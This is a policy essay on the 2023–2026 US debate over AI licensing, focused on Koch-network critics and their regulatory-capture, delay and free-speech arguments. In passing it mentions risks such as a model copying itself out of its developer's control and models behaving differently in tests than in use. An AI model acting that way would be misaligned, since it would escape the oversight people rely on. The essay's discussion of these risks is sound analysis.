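# Koch Network Critiques of AI Licensing and the Regulatory Capture Argument

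## The 2023 licensing proposals and the Koch-funded groups that opposed them

AI licensing requires developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI models. The United States had no such rule in 2023. The idea reached Congress on 16 May, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, recommended it to a Senate subcommittee. Microsoft backed his proposal nine days later. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, made a licensing regime the first item in their outline for an AI law.

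Some of the most persistent opposition came from free-market analysts and advocacy groups with ties to Charles Koch, the Kansas industrialist who has financed libertarian and conservative causes for decades. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute (a Washington think tank), Neil Chilson (a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission) and the campaign group Americans for Prosperity mainly argued that licences would protect the leading AI companies from competition.

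### Licences, registration and premarket approval

Under a licensing regime, anyone who wants to do the licensed activity must first apply, meet conditions and get permission, which the authority can refuse or later withdraw. Banks operate this way. Registration is lighter. A company notifies a government body that it exists or that it has built a model, and the notice by itself doesn't give that body power to stop anything. Premarket approval applies to individual products. For example, a drug company must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each new drug meets a standard before selling it, however good the company's record.

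An AI licence could work like a banking licence, which a company needs in order to operate, or like premarket approval for drugs, with a new licence required for each system and granted only if it passes safety tests. The 2023 proposals used "licence" in both senses, sometimes within a paragraph, and much of the later disagreement depended on which one people had in mind.

### What Altman and Microsoft asked for

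In his opening statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). His written statement (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*) was softer because it proposed "licensing or registration requirements", and registration alone would not have given the government a veto.

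Under questioning, Altman took the stronger position. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence, and asked whether an agency should be able to grant and revoke AI licences. Altman agreed. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules, Altman first proposed a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety standards with tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control.

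Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where the licensing threshold would fall. Altman replied that the amount of computing power used in training was the easiest measure, but that he preferred a list of capabilities, such as manipulating a person's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create novel biological agents. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to download, would operate under a different framework if they stayed below the threshold. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He said one danger of a new agency was that it could impose a burden that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for much more powerful future systems and was not needed for existing models.

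So Altman asked for rules that would burden his own company and relieve its smaller rivals. But the cutoff might not stay where he wanted it. He told Ossoff that a computing threshold would have to change, up or down, as algorithms became more efficient.

The other witnesses did not fully support Altman's plan. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted an FDA-style safety review before any system reached a hundred million people, and an agency able to recall products. He also warned the senators about regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency, the central part of the plan, and urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

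On 25 May, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI and the host of its models, endorsed Altman's call in a white paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. The company proposed a new regulator and licences for both training and deploying "highly capable" models. Applicants would give advance notice of large training runs, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and submit them to extensive testing by internal and outside experts before release, with monitoring afterwards. Microsoft wanted to begin with a computing threshold, which it called an imperfect proxy, and replace it with a capability threshold as soon as one could be defined.

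Microsoft's blueprint went further than Altman had by also proposing licences for operators of the data centres that test or run these models, with conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and possibly export controls. Borrowing from banking rules against money laundering, Microsoft suggested that developers should have to "know the cloud" they run on, and that cloud operators should in some cases have to know who is using a model. It added that a licensed facility need not belong to a giant cloud provider and that developers could build and license their own, though Microsoft was one of the few companies that already ran such facilities at scale.

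Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also discussed licensing in a speech that day. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* quoted him as wanting it so that "the agency is informed of the testing" before a model is released. Informing an agency is close to registration, while the white paper went much further and proposed requirements for obtaining a licence.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

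The short outline published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal covered licensing in a single paragraph. Companies would register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to supply information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents.

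The body could audit companies that sought licences and would cooperate with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general with their own powers. It would also report on technical developments and AI's economic effects, such as changes in employment, and keep a public database of models and incidents. The senators, who had heard Marcus's warning, included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to limit capture and the revolving door between agency and industry.

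The senators proposed licensing a much wider range of systems than Altman had. He had reserved licensing for systems more powerful than those of 2023, while they named GPT-4, which was already on the market, and added facial recognition, which has little to do with frontier models. They gave no computing threshold or list of dangerous capabilities. They also didn't say how long a decision might take, on what grounds the licensing body could reject an applicant, or what would happen to models already in use. The wording was loose enough that a critic could read the paragraph as either a narrow rule for a few giants or a permit system for a large part of the software industry.

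Microsoft liked the framework, and Smith wrote in the company's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* that it included many of the principles Microsoft favoured. He appeared before the subcommittee on 12 September alongside William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Congress passed no licensing statute, and the two senators returned in 2025 with a bill on government evaluation of advanced models.

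### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made the fullest argument for a licence. Twenty-four researchers and lawyers wrote it, some of them employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper started from three features of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time: dangerous abilities can appear without anyone planning or predicting them, developers have trouble preventing misuse once a model is in wide use, and capabilities spread quickly. In February 2023, for example, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, on several websites.

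Much of the case for licensing depends on this last point. Ordinary enforcement punishes a company after it has broken a rule, which works fairly well when the regulator can still order the product off the shelves. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If a release is irreversible and could do very great harm, a check beforehand could prevent damage that a later fine would not repair. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries where governments already require permission first.

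They also considered requiring licences for development, before any release, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and a company may use one internally long before the public sees it. They cited as precedents experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights, and the federal programme for dangerous pathogens. Laboratories in that programme "register", but they also undergo security assessments and inspections, so a registration scheme can still be fairly strict.

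The same paper contains several of the reservations that critics later pressed. It supports licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and warns that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It also accepts that a regulator without enough expertise is vulnerable to capture and that regulation can strengthen incumbents. It proposes remedies including subsidies for smaller developers, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and cooling-off periods before officials can join companies they regulated. The paper concedes that methods for testing dangerous capabilities were at an early stage, which is a problem for licensing because a licence that depends on passing a test protects the public only as well as the test does.

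The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was less hesitant in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). It expected that AI could pose catastrophic risks within three to ten years and concluded that safety practices could no longer be optional. It supported licences for models of GPT-4's class and wanted the licensing body to examine an applicant's technical safeguards, its protection against theft, and its evidence on model abilities such as writing malware or designing biological weapons. The thresholds would move as training methods improved, so that developers could not avoid licensing by getting the same capability from less computing power.

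The group proposed a "fast-track" exemption form to reduce the burden on developers of models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, and gave fraud detection and demand forecasting as examples. Firms would still have to deal with the agency to get the exemption, and it is odd for a rule about catastrophic risk to require anything of companies that make fraud-detection software.

### The critics and their ties to Koch

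Charles Koch and his associates run their political and charitable work through organisations now mostly called Stand Together. Stand Together Trust alone spent $158.7 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust*. The trust's directors include Brian Hooks, who heads Stand Together, and Koch's son Chase.

Americans for Prosperity belongs to this network. Charles Koch and his late brother David founded it in 2004, and it lobbies and campaigns for lower taxes and lighter regulation. KochDocs (2022), an archive critical of the network, used the group's tax filing to place it in the network's ownership structure, but noted that some of the organisations' disclosures were inconsistent.

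R Street, by contrast, is an independent think tank, founded in 2012, that takes Koch money but gets much more from other funders. Grantable's *R Street Institute*, a compilation of US tax filings, lists three grants from the Charles Koch Institute between 2020 and 2022, totalling $935,000. It records $28.3 million from 58 funders between 2018 and 2025. The Koch Institute gave about 3.3 per cent of that, making it the tenth-largest funder. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, whose giving leans towards climate, education and democratic institutions, gave $7.1 million, or about a quarter. The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation gave $2.1 million.

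Grantable's list of R Street's 2024 grants omits $100,000 from another Koch organisation, Stand Together Chamber of Commerce, which is recorded in Kindora's *About Stand Together Chamber of Commerce*. Adding it brings the known Koch total to $1.035 million and the share to a little under 4 per cent. Both services rely on grantmakers' tax filings, so they miss gifts from individuals and most companies. The percentages are therefore shares of recorded grants, which may differ from R Street's whole budget. The missing gifts could raise or lower the Koch share, but they would have to be very large for R Street to be mainly Koch-funded.

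Thierer's connection to the Koch network predates his job at R Street. Before joining in 2022, he spent more than a decade at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. InfluenceWatch lists Mercatus among the organisations that regularly receive grants from the Charles Koch Foundation. Hooks was executive director of Mercatus before he moved to the Koch organisations. Thierer's 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, which Mercatus published, argued that inventors should be free to try new technologies without asking officials first, and his opposition to AI licensing applies the same view.

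Of the two, Chilson has the closer tie to the network, which employed him directly. After leaving the Federal Trade Commission, he worked on technology policy at the Charles Koch Institute (since renamed Stand Together Fellowships) and at Stand Together. He then moved to Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity, which the Charles Koch Foundation helped establish. He later became head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group led by the Center's former director, Christopher Koopman.

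No Koch grant to R Street is known to have been for work on AI licensing. The 2024 grant was for general operating support, which a recipient may spend as it likes. The Koch Institute made its grants from 2020 to 2022, before Altman's testimony, so they cannot have been intended to oppose his proposal, though they may have helped pay for technology work in general. The network's filings could still include a grant with a narrower purpose.

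Funding helps explain why an argument has full-time advocates, and it gives readers reason to look for evidence those advocates leave out. But even a full list of grants could not show that the argument is wrong, and it would seldom show that money produced the opinion, because donors look for people who already agree with them. It is hard to tell whether money produced Thierer's view, for example, because he held it before the R Street grants but developed it at a centre that Koch money supported.

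Koch, Inc., the family's conglomerate, also has a commercial interest in AI. It owns Molex, which makes connectors and cabling for data centres, and Infor, a business-software company that sells AI features. Both stand to gain from rapid AI growth, and Microsoft's plan to license data centres would have applied to some of Molex's customers. This interest is indirect, and much smaller than the stake OpenAI and Microsoft had in the rules they were recommending. Those worried about AI's dangers also had financial backing. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI policy fellows who worked in congressional offices.

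## Would licensing protect the leading AI companies from competition?

Americans for Prosperity, in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, made the competition argument against licensing in the week of Altman's 2023 testimony. It argued that compliance costs keep entrepreneurs out of a market, and that a company already "baked in as an incumbent" can easily afford to support a licence. Thierer and Chilson set out a fuller version in June, in an essay for the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Together the two texts give this argument:

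1. All agencies tend towards capture, and those that write rules for a single industry run the highest risk.
2. Incumbents, the companies already leading the market, help to write the first rules.
3. Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small rivals than on incumbents.
4. The agency and the incumbents share an interest in not being disrupted by newcomers.
5. Licensing would therefore entrench today's leading AI companies and hold back alternatives such as open-source models.

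Thierer and Chilson expected incumbents to benefit from raising rivals' costs, a strategy in which a company supports a rule that burdens it because the rule burdens its competitors more. The strategy is profitable only if the company gains more from weaker competition than it spends on compliance. A company can benefit this way even if it sincerely supports the rule for safety reasons.

### What a licence would cost large and small developers

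The claim about costs is the easiest to support, and at least one incumbent has admitted it. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that a company of Facebook's size had the resources to follow new social media regulations, but that a smaller company just starting out might find it harder. Nick Gillespie recalled this testimony in the libertarian magazine Reason in June 2026.

An illustrative example shows why. Suppose that getting and keeping a licence costs $10 million a year, whatever the size of the developer, and that a second version of the law exempts anyone whose yearly development budget is below $100 million. (Nobody has estimated these figures for a real licence.)

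| Development budget | Licence cost as a share of budget, no exemption | With an exemption below $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $100 million | 10% | 10% |
| $200 million | 5% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |

Without the exemption, the rule barely affects the largest developer but could put the smallest out of business. A small firm that is exempt pays nothing, which is roughly what Altman promised start-ups in 2023. Americans for Prosperity responded that a start-up that might be better than OpenAI would have no incentive to grow past an arbitrary size, because success would bring the compliance costs.

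This answer is strong for firms close to the threshold, which are the main ones it discourages from growing. In the example, a company with $105 million to spend can put $99 million into development and stay exempt, but buying a licence would leave it only $95 million for development. Crossing the threshold leaves it with more to spend on development only when it has over $110 million in total. But a company that plans to jump from $50 million to $500 million would pay only 2 per cent of its budget for the licence, which would seldom change its decision. A legislature could also soften the jump in costs at the threshold by phasing in the duties or subsidising compliance.

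A more serious problem with thresholds is that the frontier keeps moving. Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center pointed out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models and eventually reaches small firms that may be unable to comply. He expected any costly AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly twelve months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to develop now could cost $10 million in two years. If the law required a licence for that level of capability, the $10 million compliance cost would grow from 1 per cent of the development budget to 100 per cent. The agency could keep raising the threshold to spare small firms, but the licensing requirement would then stop covering the capabilities that had justified it.

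For the most expensive models, though, compliance is a small part of what keeps rivals out. Anyone who can raise a billion dollars for computing can probably raise another ten million for a licence. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, quotes an AI policy expert interviewed in early 2024, an economist at a US think tank, who said that the idea of building regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs.

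Open-source developers would find some licence conditions impossible to meet, however much they spent. Ball noted that developers who publish their models often can't monitor how people use them, and can't guarantee that safeguards stay in place once others have the weights. Microsoft's 2023 plan included monitoring after release. A licence with that condition could amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. Supporters of licensing might accept this result, since nobody can recall a published model. The critics are probably right that licensing would reduce competition from open-source developers, but they would still have to show that this loss matters more than the risk of publishing such models.

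### How much influence the companies have over the rules

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, lists three conditions that make an industry prone to regulatory capture: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and resources concentrated in a few hands. AI meets all three. Ball added that capture can happen without corruption, because officials who deal every day with the only people who understand a technology find it hard not to defer to them.

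Thierer and Chilson's warning about single-industry regulators is hard to reconcile with their objection, in the same essay, that an AI agency would regulate the whole economy because AI has uses in every industry, and would become "a miniature version of all of government". An agency that answers to hospitals, banks and film studios as well as AI developers isn't a single-industry regulator, and its constituents would want different things from it. The capture warning applies better to a narrow body that licenses only a few frontier developers, but much of the objection about scope wouldn't apply to that body.

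Ball also opposed a central AI regulator, but he doubted that AI companies would be the only ones to capture it. He wrote that technology companies had been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory moats in recent decades. He worried more about the industries that AI threatens, such as education, health care, law and the media. They could press a central regulator to slow AI down, for example by requiring licensed professionals to review AI outputs that compete with their own work. Such capture would hurt OpenAI as well as its rivals.

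Industry played a large part in the early debate. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the 2023 and 2024 AI hearings of the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Wei and colleagues cited a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, with industry hiring 85 per cent of them. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they identified 27 patterns of capture, some of them also seen in the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

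It is less clear what the companies want from this influence. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This covers a strict licence that shuts out newcomers, but also a weak rule or no rule at all. In most of their 17 interviews, the experts worried that industry would get regulation that was too weak. Only three interviews covered companies using AI policy to affect competition, and in two of those the expert doubted that barriers to entry were a goal or would matter.

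A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues an account closer to Thierer and Chilson's. The staffer said large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to reach the same level. A licence based on safety tests that the leading companies had designed for themselves would work well as a way to raise rivals' costs like this.

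The sample was small, and the researchers recruited some of it through referrals, so the counts don't measure how often each kind of capture happens. The interviews also took place when AI companies had earned little from their products and had less market share to defend. Most interviewees didn't think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured yet. Even so, the study reveals a gap in the critics' argument, because evidence that companies influence the rules doesn't show that they use that influence to make the rules stricter.

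### Evidence from licensed occupations

Thierer had argued against licences, mostly those for workers, for several years before the AI debate. In essays he posted on the Technology Liberation Front blog from 2018 to 2020, he and his Mercatus colleague Trace Mitchell criticised state rules that require a licence to work in certain occupations. Americans for Prosperity also campaigned to reform these rules, with a video that drew attention for its treatment of cosmetology licences.

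Thierer cited figures showing that about 5 per cent of American workers needed a licence in the 1950s and about 30 per cent do now. A 2015 report by the Obama administration found that licensing raised prices by between 3 and 16 per cent, and that most research found no improvement in quality or in public health and safety. The economist Morris Kleiner estimated that licensing could mean up to 2.85 million fewer jobs nationwide and cost consumers $203 billion a year. The burden is also uneven. According to another Mercatus researcher, requiring a barber's licence reduces the probability that a Black person works as a barber by 17.3 per cent.

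*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, reviewed the same field and found the evidence more mixed. Some studies found that licensing improved wages and employment in the licensed occupations, while others found that it harmed them. Studies of previously unregulated health occupations, including one on early midwifery laws and deaths in childbirth, found that licensing improved the quality of care. But the paper also cited research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state would license health occupations, which supports the capture argument.

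These numbers don't apply directly to AI. Occupational licences raise prices by reducing the supply of workers in trades with thousands of potential entrants. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and the cost of computing already keeps most others out. With so few competitors, an AI licence could harm competition more than a barber's licence does if it stopped even one new entrant, but it would do almost no harm if it stopped nobody. The 3 to 16 per cent figure can't be used to predict which would happen.

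The possible benefits of licensing barbers and licensing AI also differ. A bad haircut harms one customer, who can go elsewhere next time. Supporters of AI licensing worried about rare disasters that would harm people who had never used the product, and studies of everyday service quality can't measure whether a licence prevents those. In 2018 Thierer and Mitchell proposed limiting occupational rules to those "demonstrably necessary and carefully tailored" to legitimate health, safety or welfare goals, and they objected most to licences for jobs that posed no such risk. By their own test, the case for an AI licence depends on how dangerous the models are, which can't be judged from evidence about barbers.

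The growth of licensing from 5 to 30 per cent of workers is more relevant. Thierer and Mitchell described how governments once licensed only the most dangerous occupations but later extended licensing to trades with little risk. AI licensing could spread in the same way, and the Blumenthal-Hawley outline already covered facial recognition as well as the largest models.

### Whether a regulator could run the system

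Guha and colleagues at Stanford also asked whether an AI licence could work at all. A regulator can design a crash test for cars because it knows how cars crash. General-purpose models have no single task, and developers may not know all the uses when they build them, so it is hard to decide in advance which tests a model must pass. Developers also update models often, and the regulator would have to decide when an update is large enough to need a new application. As methods improve, small models could match larger ones. Either capable systems would then fall outside the rule, or the agency would receive more applications than it could handle. Foreign developers could also ignore the licence.

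These practical problems make the competition problem worse. An agency that can't write its own tests is likely to borrow them from the companies it licenses. Repeated applications add to the fixed costs that are hardest for small firms to afford. Guha and colleagues expected licensing to harm competition more than registration or disclosure would, and warned that very demanding conditions could work as a partial ban.

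But weak enforcement could also undermine the protection that licensing gives leading companies. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, made this point in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The FCC had to track down pirate radio stations, including one run from a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expected open-source models to make "pirate AI" just as easy. A licence won't protect OpenAI from a good free foreign model that customers can download. It would mainly stop American competitors that obey the law, so an unenforceable licence might protect foreign developers more than domestic incumbents.

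Wheeler otherwise agreed with much of the critics' case. The FCC oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and he had watched a system meant to serve the public turn into one that protected the licence holders. Broadcasters had gradually weakened the duties that came with their licences. His experience supports Thierer and Chilson's claim that a regulator and its incumbents come to share interests. But a radio licence has to exclude somebody, because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place without interference, whereas an AI regulator could license every developer that met the standard.

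Despite all this, Wheeler wanted a new federal agency for AI. He called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea": he accepted its standards and its dedicated regulator but rejected its licence. His standards would apply to everyone who offers AI, and would govern effects such as fraud and discrimination while leaving the design of models to developers. (Brookings, which published the piece, receives unrestricted donations from Google, Meta and Microsoft.)

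Wheeler's plan would create an agency but not require a licence, whereas Thierer and Chilson treated the two together. Newcomers could start work without waiting for permission. But companies could still capture the agency, and rules for all providers would impose costs on small developers whom Altman's threshold would have exempted. Whether newcomers would be better off depends on how demanding the standards are.

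### What the companies asked for later

A leading company's request for a rule doesn't prove that the rule would serve the company, though the phrase "Sam Altman's regulatory moat" can suggest that it does. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies may also ask for regulation because they want to look good or want predictable rules, and one thought that some companies could be sincere about public safety. Companies can also misjudge their own interests. The request is a reason to look closely at a rule, but an estimate of who would pay and who would gain is still needed.

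OpenAI's later conduct makes the inference harder to defend. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI also supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The same article describes a $100 million push against tougher AI laws by Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that planned to support candidates friendly to the AI industry and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

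If Altman's request for licensing in 2023 was evidence that licences serve OpenAI, his opposition in 2025 should count as evidence that they don't. A critic could answer that OpenAI supports whatever helps it at the time, and that by 2025 it had a chance of avoiding binding rules altogether. That may well be true, but if both support and opposition count as signs of self-interest, we can't infer from the company's position which policy would protect it. The same caution applies to Andreessen Horowitz, which has accused others of seeking regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of such accusations when they serve the accuser's own interests.

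Anthropic, another leading developer, went further and drafted a bill. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the companies periodically. The companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

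Anthropic's draft bill contained no licence for developers, and safety advocates attacked it as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July that would require evaluators to have a licence. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also override several state laws on frontier AI and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

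Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had promoted openly since June, and called them "sensible policies". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim also said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

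The episode supports Thierer and Chilson's claim that incumbents help write the first rules, since Anthropic wrote a whole bill. But the critics had predicted a demanding system that only large companies could afford, and Anthropic proposed one that makes it hard for the government to stop anyone. Its proposal is much closer to the capture through weak rules that most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared.

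Anthropic's draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model. Someone worried about regulatory capture might welcome this, because the department couldn't write those rules in an incumbent's favour. But it also couldn't tighten them as the technology changes. Hashim noted that, with state laws displaced, stronger rules would have to come from Congress.

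## Delay, free speech and political control over approvals

Thierer, Chilson and Americans for Prosperity also had objections that would apply even if licensing treated every developer fairly. They expected it to delay useful models, restrict speech, require intrusive monitoring of private computing and give officials power they could use against companies they dislike.

### The cost of waiting for approval

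Thierer and Chilson made the argument about delay in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Out of Control. Their main example is propranolol, a beta blocker. By their account, the FDA first approved the drug in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to allow its use for high blood pressure and angina. They cited estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. They also recalled the AIDS patients and activists who protested outside the agency in 1988 for access to experimental treatments.

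Thierer and Chilson blamed these delays on incentives. Officials get blamed when a drug they approved harms someone, but rarely for the people who die waiting, whom Thierer and Chilson called the "invisible graveyard". A cautious official will therefore ask for more evidence than a fair count of lives would justify. They expected an AI regulator to behave the same way and do more damage, because one general-purpose model can be useful in medicine, cybersecurity and many other fields.

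A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, they noted, while AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months. The comparison is uneven because the drug figure covers everything from discovery to registration, and research and clinical trials take up most of that time. The FDA aims to review a standard application in about ten months. Even that would use up most of a model's commercial life, so the critics are right that an AI regulator couldn't work at the FDA's pace. A 30-day review, the longest the Trump administration asked for in June 2026, would take up about 7 to 10 per cent of that life.

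Counting the lives lost to delay also leaves out the harm that an approval process prevents, which is just as hard to see. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, and the United States escaped most of the birth defects that the drug caused in Europe. Thierer and Chilson wanted any safety evaluation to include the benefits lost by waiting, but a fair evaluation would also have to include the disasters avoided.

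Suppose, for illustration, that delaying a model by a month costs the public $2 billion in lost benefits, and that the tests catch half of all dangerous models. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous, multiplied by the damage it would do, is more than $4 billion. A 1-in-250 chance of a $1 trillion disaster is exactly the break-even point. If the tests caught only one dangerous model in twenty, the risk would have to be ten times larger to justify the same delay.

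So a lot depends on how good the tests are. Carpenter and Ezell examined this in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) by asking what makes approval work for drugs. They defined approval regulation as mandatory testing with a regulator's veto. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Open Philanthropy supported the project.

A drug is a fixed molecule, so what the FDA approves is what patients take. Its likely harms, such as liver damage, are well known, and researchers can use large trials to measure how often they occur. The regulator also knows that the trials are happening. Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Other companies can alter a model after its release by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Nobody has a full list of the possible harms, let alone their probabilities, and a model may behave well in tests and differently in use. Carpenter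 and Ezell compared this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a bad enough fall in house prices.

Enforcement would be hard too. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face no comparable scrutiny. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish their tests once a drug is on sale. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies promised for drugs it approved in 2008.

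Some features of the AI industry do suit approval. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator can find them, and a company that will need approval for its next model has a reason to behave well with its current one. Carpenter and Ezell thought the conditions for an effective regime might not exist yet but could develop. The FDA began in 1906 with the power to remove drugs already on the market. It gained premarket review in the 1930s, and Congress added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledged that if AI regulators learned this slowly, the worst harms could occur first and be hard to recover from.

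Carpenter and Ezell's paper supports the critics' conclusion that Congress shouldn't copy the FDA now, but mostly for a different reason. Thierer and Chilson worried that the regulator would block good models. The paper's evidence suggests that the regulator might also approve dangerous ones, because it wouldn't know what to look for.

### Permission before speaking

In 2023 Americans for Prosperity called licences for social media and AI "a backhanded attempt to license speech". In 2026 Thierer and Chilson wrote that a drug-like approval process for tools that generate speech sounded like an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government imposes a prior restraint when it blocks speech or publication in advance instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. American courts presume that such restraints violate the First Amendment.

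The argument depends on which part of an AI system counts as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, concluded that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models but not the models' weights. They started from a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program that its author couldn't export or publish without a government licence. A federal district court agreed with him that the requirement was a prior restraint. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which programmers read and discuss, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and doesn't bind other courts.

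Training algorithms resemble source code because engineers write, read and teach them. Mark and Scher compared weights to object code because weights are billions or trillions of numbers that nobody reads to learn another person's ideas. On this view, requiring a licence to publish weights would be much easier to defend than requiring one to publish research on how to make them.

But Mark and Scher also thought courts would probably protect the text a model produces as the speech of the person using it. This helps the critics, because a regulator that blocks a model's release also blocks everything people would have written with it. Mark and Scher still expected approval rules to survive as what they called an administrative prior restraint. Courts have sometimes accepted permit systems for expression when the procedure is strict. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case,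 the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, with prompt review by a judge.

Mark and Scher, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that restricting dangerous models is in the public interest. But they conceded that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could impose such restrictions, and that the usual rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. Critics could use both points. The speech objection is a strong reason to write a licence narrowly, with short deadlines and access to a court, but it probably doesn't rule out licensing altogether.

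### Monitoring private computing

A licence to train large models works only if the government can find people who train them without one. Thierer told TIME, in *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, that this would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance, and he doubted that other countries, particularly China, would follow the same rules. He had made the international argument in a June 2023 R Street Institute study, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He called proposals for a worldwide AI regulator unwise and unlikely to work, because no major power would restrict itself while its adversaries were improving their algorithms. That September, he wrote on the Technology Liberation Front blog that policymakers risked replacing a hypothetical danger from powerful AI with a real one, authoritarian control over computation and science.

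Carpenter and Ezell's work suggests a less intrusive way to enforce a licence. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power, money and electricity that it usually happens in large data centres, where the companies that supply the computing can notice it. An inspector would need records from a few such sites and would not have to monitor personal laptops. This would burden cloud companies, but it is closer to bank reporting rules than to mass surveillance.

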